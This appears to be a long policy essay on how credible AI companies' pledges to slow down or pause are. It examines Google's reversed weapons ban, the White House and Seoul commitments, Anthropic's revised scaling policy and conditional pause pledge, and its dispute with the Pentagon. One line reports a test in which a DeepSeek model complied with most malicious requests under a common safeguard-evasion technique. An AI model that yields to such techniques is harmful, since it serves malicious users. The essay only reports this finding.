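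The clause has a design flaw, however sincerely OpenAI means it. It was meant to prevent a late race so close that nobody would have time for safety precautions. In a race that close, no project is clearly in front, so the clause does not apply. It would apply if one careful project had pulled well ahead of OpenAI, but that project would already have time to slow down.

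## Google's withdrawn weapons promise and the record of other voluntary commitments

A foreign government can judge a new pledge by its wording and by what became of AI companies' earlier voluntary promises, some of which are now old enough to check. In the best-known reversal, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in 2025.

Google's weapons promise concerned how it would use AI, not how fast it would develop it, so a company could drop such a promise and still be willing to slow down. The case is relevant to anti-racing pledges because Google justified the change partly by international competition, which would also put pressure on companies to abandon a pledge against racing.

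### From Project Maven to the Pentagon's classified networks

Google made the promise after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, a programme under which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned in May. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* puts the number of signatures above 4,000. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, and about a week later, on 7 June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published its AI Principles.

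Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. A fourth item ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern Google's research and products, and in the next paragraph stated "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

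A day later, Google published the same principles in Chinese on its China blog, including the weapons ban and the sentence about adapting (Pichai, 2018, *Google 的AI*).

The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy that Jewish World Review cites, but it was gone on 4 February. Google replaced it with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google kept a general commitment to international law and human rights.

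Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post mainly about the company's annual safety report. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own principles. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They did not mention the weapons promise. When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson referred reporters back to the post, according to Fortune (2025). AFP also noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration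 a few weeks earlier, though the timing alone does not show a connection.

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Chinese readers could also learn about Google's contract from 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (2026), an article for the news site Guancha that relayed a BBC investigation. The contract lets the military use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only when they lack appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had just resigned from DeepMind, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon does with its AI. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts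 against its AI Principles.

Alex Turner, another former DeepMind researcher, campaigned inside the company against the deal. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted after the signing that Google's principles "haven't changed". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Google had already revised them in February 2025, unless Hassabis meant the revised version.

### What a rival could infer about a promise to slow down

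Google made and dropped its promise under the same chief executive, Pichai. The value of military AI had changed, as had the government that wanted to buy it, so this looks like a case of what Patell and Guest call power shift. Knowing and trusting a company's leader is therefore not enough for a foreign government.

The case also suggests that employees can do little to enforce a promise. They got their way on Project Maven in 2018, but in 2026 Google signed despite Turner's campaign. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports the resignation of the engineer Sofia Liguori, who told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation if they spoke up. A company has little to lose by breaking a promise if it expects its staff to complain but stay.

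Google's stated reasons may matter more to Beijing than the withdrawal itself. A company that believes democracies should lead in AI has a reason not to slow down whenever a Chinese laboratory gets close, which is when a pledge to do so would matter most. Chinese military researchers had already treated DeepMind's AlphaGo as an achievement of American state power, and the classified contract gives them better grounds for that view.

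Google's weapons ban is an imperfect precedent for a pledge to slow AI development. The ban was unilateral, so competitors could take the military work Google turned down, whereas a company can make a pledge to slow down conditional on its rivals doing the same. The ban also protected other people, while a pause in developing a dangerous system would protect Google too, which gives the company a selfish reason to keep that kind of promise.

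### The White House commitments

The broadest test of whether companies keep their word concerns promises they made to the Biden administration. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for instance, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' capabilities. None of the commitments limits the pace of development. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

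Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 scores. They agreed on 76% of these and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The study counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

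The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average for that category was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, even though it has a good reason for secrecy. On other points the scoring was generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them earned full marks because they make no such models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step toward meeting a commitment even if the company acted against it elsewhere.

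The differences between indicators are more useful to a foreign government than the average. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Companies had the best record on promises that required the least sacrifice, and giving up a lead would require a great deal. The results on model weights also suggest that any pause would be hard to verify, because companies have commercial and security reasons to hide much of what an outsider would need to check, such as what they are training and how well they guard the resulting models.

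### The Seoul promise to halt development

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come much closer to an anti-racing pledge. The companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies did not make this promise conditional on what their competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

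At least some Chinese experts took the promise seriously. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* and wanted them "supported for actions". A quotation supplied for the hosts' press release is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought.

At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

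The easiest part of the Seoul promise to check is the duty to publish a safety framework, which sets out the thresholds and what the company will do if a model crosses them. Companies had to publish theirs by the next summit, in France in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Four more companies signed after the original group, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models, shows where all 20 stood in December 2025.

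| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Eight of the 20 had thus failed to deliver a document, including all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. The American companies that worry Beijing most did deliver, but writing a framework is easy for them, so the content of their frameworks is more telling evidence.

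*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 published frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a framework combining the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could do much better by adopting each other's provisions.

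Their findings on halting are less reassuring to a foreign government than the overall scores. Most companies had weakened the Seoul promise with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and usually left the final decision to their executives. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms an outsider could verify. A foreign government could not tell when the promise applies, as with OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause.

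Several companies also made their commitments depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. There is a case for such clauses, since one company's restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available. In a race, however, they release every company from its promise as soon as the least careful one moves ahead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same pressure on voluntary commitments in general, in which a company that spends less on safety can undercut the others and tempt them to follow.

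*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) concludes that outsiders often cannot tell whether the companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning reviews of their own compliance.

### Revised, broken or kept at a cost

A defender of the companies could object that much of this record shows promises being revised rather than broken. EPIC, an American privacy group, called the change of February 2025 a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). A year later, Google (2026) described it as an update reflecting its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". The original wording supports Google, because Pichai had reserved the right to adapt. The Seoul signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. A company that never revised its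 safety rules while AI changed this fast would also be following bad rules.

An open revision also gives other countries some warning. Nearly 15 months passed between Google's removal of the weapons ban and the Pentagon's announcement of the classified agreements. If a company waited that long to resume work after dropping a promise to slow down, a rival state would have time to react. But Google had no obligation to give notice, and a state that had slowed its own programme because of the promise would not get the lost time back.

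In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how openly the 12 companies revised their safety frameworks. Zhu collected every version Zhu could find and compared successive versions commitment by commitment. In eight revisions where the company published an account of its changes, Zhu found 392 changes that altered what a commitment required. For 64% of them, the company's account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction. That figure includes changes the company mentioned only vaguely, and without those it falls to 30%. xAI published no account of four further revisions.

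One of the changes bears directly on racing because it affects the threshold that Google DeepMind's framework sets for models that speed up AI research. The earlier version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of such acceleration, while the new version refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its thresholds as "sharpened".

Zhu also found that companies had weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75% of the existing commitments they changed. They were less open about weakening commitments than strengthening them, failing to fully identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, and counting all of these as strengthenings would lower the share of changes for the worse to just under half. Google DeepMind's most recent revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.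 Zhu coded the changes with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and no second person checked the coding independently, so the exact percentages are less secure than the overall pattern. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write the announcements may be keener to describe what is new. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its safety policy, but still left readers to find many of the individual changes themselves.

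The law has so far done little to make these commitments harder to revise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of that size would matter little to frontier companies, so, going by Quek's experiments, it adds little to their credibility. A company could also change its framework before doing what the old version forbade, since the state requires only that it publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

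Some companies have accepted losses over a principle. Google let the Maven contract go, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported, but it announced this before it published its principles, so the decision is better evidence of its employees' influence in 2018 than of a promise kept. Anthropic is a clearer case, because it lost its US government work by refusing to allow unrestricted military use. By May 2026 Google had agreed to the use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose". A foreign government that judged American companies by their average record would miss this difference, and it has more reason to believe a company that has already refused its own government something. However, Anthropic could keep training new models throughout the dispute, whereas a promise to stop training would require it to give up the work on which the rest of its business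 depends.

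## Anthropic's changing position on racing and pausing

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training under certain conditions, whatever its competitors did. It replaced that promise with a weaker one in February 2026. In June 2026, it added that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Throughout this period it also urged the US government to keep China behind in AI, so a foreign analyst has to reconcile that position with its statements about pausing.

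### Near the front, but not at it

*Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the case Anthropic's founders made for building a technology they feared when they started the company in 2021. It argues that the most serious dangers might emerge only in systems near human level and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so safety researchers needed frontier models to study. The company admitted that this work could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It also warned that rapid progress might "trigger competitive races" in which companies or nations deploy AI they cannot trust.

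To avoid adding to the pressure, Anthropic generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It also held back the first Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022, and used it for safety research in the meantime.

Anthropic also said that if making AI safe proved close to impossible, its role could include "halting AI progress in the meantime" while researchers worked on the problem. It committed to acting as if safety might be that difficult until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but it did not specify what evidence would be sufficient.

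In private, the company seems to have gone further. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the AI race but not lead it, to avoid accelerating it. The commenter wondered how this fitted with the release of Claude, which seemed more advanced than any public model. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed after talks with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that this was a firm policy, while some employees later remembered it as a strategy for that period. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as setting new industry benchmarks.

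This assurance was easier for outsiders to check than most anti-racing pledges, because they could compare released models. But Anthropic never published it as a commitment, so when the company took the lead, it had no text to revise and no duty to explain the change.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. At each level, the company needed certain protections before it could train or release models with certain dangerous abilities. Level 3, for instance, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and required security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model.

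Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply". It would test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. The company aimed for the tests to trigger a warning with a sixfold margin before the real danger point. If a test triggered a warning and the protections for the next level were not ready, training would stop while Anthropic investigated. It would resume only once the protections were in place or the warning proved false.

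This was a stronger signal than OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that preparation would cost something before any pause began. Customers would keep the models they already had, so the company could stop training without losing all its income. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out using equally dangerous competitors as an excuse, writing that another company's hazardous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk.

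The restrictions had one narrow exception that a foreign government would notice. Anthropic could imagine loosening them substantially in an extreme emergency, if "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governmental authorities, which made the US government a party to the decision.

Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy, in what it called a "race to the top", and to some extent they did. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents.

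The promise to pause never burdened Anthropic much. The company introduced its level 3 protections in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. That month it also narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant dangers did not depend on such theft. Anthropic had been scrupulous about some details, and in 2024 it reported its own small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

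### What the February 2026 revision changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the demanding requirements for containing catastrophic risk to the second category and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

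In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress. A Chinese company close behind Anthropic would affect the two commitments differently.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Effect of a Chinese company close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead | The commitment lapses |
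| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until it matches their safety | The commitment applies only if the Chinese company can show this too |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | None |

Neither commitment to delay applies in a close race against a careless competitor. A pause would be most valuable in such a race, and the prospect of one led Anthropic to change the policy. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast. Several competitors had already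 tied their safety frameworks to one another's conduct. Anthropic had rejected that reasoning in its 2023 footnote but now adopted it.

Anthropic gave further reasons in an accompanying announcement. It said its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. It also said that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher-level protections alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a shorter explanation that the company gave Business Insider,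 which mentions "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company was therefore approaching the capability levels at which the old promise could have become hard to keep. This fits Patell and Guest's warning that promises are weakest when they have to be kept.

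Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The 2023 policy allowed revisions with the board's approval, and the company adopted version 3.0 openly, before reaching the higher levels. It says it rejected the option of defining those levels so loosely that it would always comply. An openly revised commitment is more useful to a foreign government than one kept only in name. But the 2023 policy had also led readers to expect mostly incremental updates, and version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the original undertaking as a commitment to pause.

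Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. By July, it had written in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve its models' safety even outside the listed situations, a promise it can keep without pausing.

It also rewrote the definition of a highly capable model, on which both commitments to delay depend. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, compared with both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal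 year triples both computing power and efficiency, a ninefold gain overall, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This second test is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and keeps progress steady. Outsiders cannot do the calculation because it depends on Anthropic's own view of how fast AI would have advanced without automation.

The new policy gives outsiders more information by requiring Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, to have outside experts review it. These reports could help a foreign government judge how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, but they are less useful for judging whether the company would stop developing them.

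### What Anthropic told Washington about China

Anthropic's position on China has been more consistent. It has long supported export controls, the US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operated. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, faulted the Biden administration for not acting decisively enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". He most wanted senators to remember his point about access to advanced chips. Early in 2026 Amodei told Axios that selling such chips to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to the financial website Finviz.

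The fullest statement is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May. It describes two futures. In one, the United States closes loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models by harvesting their answers, and by 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the government fails to act and Chinese companies nearly catch up. Anthropic estimated the actual lead in May 2026 at several months or more. It expected American companies to widen this lead because of their advantage in chips, citing an analysis in which Huawei's 2026 output has 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

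Anthropic distinguishes the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese people and says it hopes for peaceful relations. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also has a low opinion of safety practices in China. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government institute found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

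If Anthropic keeps that opinion, the second commitment in its safety policy is unlikely to apply once a Chinese company has a highly capable model, because it applies only if *all* competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk.

Anthropic's statements about China are also more credible signals than its statements about pausing. It gave up revenue by turning away Chinese-owned customers, which a company that cared only about sales would have been reluctant to do. Its promise to pause never required a comparable sacrifice. An analyst in Beijing who applied the theory of costly signals would conclude that Anthropic sincerely wants China to stay behind in AI, but would be much less sure that it is willing to pause.

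### Whether a lead buys caution

Amodei sees no conflict between the two positions because he thinks a large lead makes caution possible. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he accepted the common objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He proposed using export controls to build a lead. He suggested that if the lead were two years, the United States could spend six months making sure its systems were safe. He added that the plan "may be futile".

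He wants such a large lead because caution would use up part of it. Six months of caution would take a quarter of a 24-month lead, half of a 12-month lead, and all of a six-month lead. With only a six-month lead, a company or government that fears losing will skip the precautions. The plan also has the advantage that the United States could slow down whether or not China trusted it, and China would have no agreement to break.

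However, a national lead does not necessarily give any one company time to slow down. If American AI were two years ahead of China's but OpenAI were a month behind Anthropic, Anthropic could not spend six months on safety without losing its lead. The first commitment in Anthropic's safety policy is the closest the company has come to putting Amodei's argument in writing, and it applies only when no competitor of any nationality is about to catch up. Export controls can hold back Chinese companies, but it would take an agreement or a law to stop American companies from using up the national lead by racing each other.

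Anthropic showed some restraint in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave about 40 organisations access instead of releasing the model publicly. But as with the first Claude, Anthropic continued development while it delayed the release, and on 9 June it released two more advanced models.

A deeper objection is that pursuing a lead can look threatening to the other side. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel threatened, and its response leaves both less secure. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy since 2022 in terms that fit this pattern, with Washington promoting its own companies' pursuit of AGI while using export controls to slow China's progress. China can observe both efforts but not the caution that Amodei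 hopes they will make possible, which lies in the future and depends on American goodwill.

Amodei's description of what a lead is worth gives China reason to worry. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic recommends a lead of one to two years. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by describing China as sharpening swords while the other side set up a Gatling gun. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states will sabotage a rival rather than accept such a disadvantage, a growing lead could provoke an attack before anyone had used the lead for safety.

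Anthropic would reply that a close race is more dangerous. In *2028* it argues that companies in such a race would release models without prudent testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also notes that Beijing launched its big programmes for a domestic chip industry years before the American controls, so China's ambition is not simply a response to them. This is a good point about chips, but China's leaders could have wanted their own industry all along and still have become more determined, or more willing to take risks, once the controls began. Whether a larger American lead would help depends on how much of China's effort comes from fear. If very little does, the lead leaves more time for safety without making China race harder, but if fear is a large part of it, trying to gain that time may set off a race in which caution is impossible.

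### From "untenable" to a conditional pledge

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI or even slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies all slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology was too valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

Less than five months later, the company's in-house research institute was more hopeful. *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, considers the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors. By the company's measurements, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Favaro and Clark would like the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. If systems existed for checking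 that developers everywhere had stopped, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

The two positions are compatible. Amodei had objected that nobody could enforce a slowdown, and the Institute's pledge applies only if someone builds the means to verify one. But the company's attitude to this obstacle changed. Amodei had treated it as a reason to give up on slowing down, while the Institute promised to research verification and to bring together policymakers, researchers and other AI companies to discuss it.

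Amodei's June essay focuses instead on his proposal for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but says that even if it does not, the coalition would put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. A Chinese official reading both documents that month would have seen the company offering to stop alongside Chinese developers while its chief executive planned to contain the Chinese government. In an essay that September, Amodei himself argued for slowing down.

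### What the pledge tells a rival

A company that makes a conditional pledge claims that it would rather see everyone stop than see everyone race. If true, this matters because many descriptions of the AI race assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by continuing while the other stops, so a promise to stop is always worth breaking. If every side most wanted a joint halt, they would need only enough confidence in each other to begin one.

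But Anthropic also describes an "enormous" incentive to cheat on a pause, because whoever secretly continued could take the lead. It considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos, and acknowledges that earlier verification systems, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, took decades to build. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that states would not want to open their most advanced systems to foreign inspection, and that even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, other countries could not force it to comply.

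But they could start training again. This threat might be enough if inspectors worked quickly. If inspectors took three months to catch a secret training run, a cheat who began level with its rivals would be three months ahead by then, while one who began a year behind would still be nine months behind. The leader therefore has less to fear from late detection than the follower, whose gap would grow from 12 months to 15 if the leader cheated. A country in China's position would need faster and more intrusive inspections than the United States, and would have to allow equally intrusive inspections at home. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a three-month lead will also matter much more than it does now.

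If every company promises to stop when all the others do, they can all keep their promises without anyone stopping, so somebody has to propose a date. The Institute wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but left all three for later. It also did not define which developers count as near the frontier, or how long a "temporary" pause might last. The central sentence is worded as a forecast of the company's behaviour ("we expect"), so the company could act differently without breaking a promise.

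China's greatest uncertainty is how a pause would affect its position. If everyone stopped while American companies were a year or two ahead, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Anthropic did not offer to relax export controls during a pause when it made its pledge, and in May it had asked Washington to tighten them. If the controls continued, American companies could keep accumulating computing power and be further ahead when training resumed. China might still accept such terms, but only if it greatly feared losing control of AI and feared that more than American power.

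Chinese scholars noticed several of these problems. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) found only a "vague willingness to participate" in a pause. The researchers pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public a week after investors valued it at $965 billion and three days before the statement, and that a reputation for safety would help it sell shares. They also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. The timing of the share filing proves little, because a company preparing to go public might well issue a warning it sincerely believed. The NSA work matters more to a Chinese reader, because it suggests that a pause in developing new models would not stop the US government from using existing ones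 against China.

The most believable part of Anthropic's message is its refusal to stop alone. Anthropic wrote that a unilateral pause "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it would change who leads without creating a wider process. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had no reason to admit this, or to give up a popular promise in February.

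## The US government's power over the companies

If an American company decided to honour an anti-racing pledge, the US government might want it to keep racing anyway. The nearest precedent is a dispute over military use of AI. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for two purposes, and the government retaliated by trying to cut it off from federal work and from every company that supplies the armed forces. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was lawful. In June, a separate order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for 19 days.

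### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. The Pentagon did not object at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

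That autumn the Department of War wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic could not enforce the restrictions itself, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter a model or switch it off after delivering it.

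Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he wanted the company to agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and bar it from working with his department, the department's partners and all other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

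On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

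The department completed the paperwork on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, had just called Anthropic a hostile party in a memo. On 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". By April, White House officials were discussing how the government might work with Anthropic on Mythos Preview.

More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the US drug regulator. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

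### The California ruling

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws with separate routes for appeal, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking out. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memo that the growing risk was partly due to the company's behaviour in the press. The restrictions had been in force for two years, but no one at the Pentagon suggested they were a security risk until after the disagreement became public.

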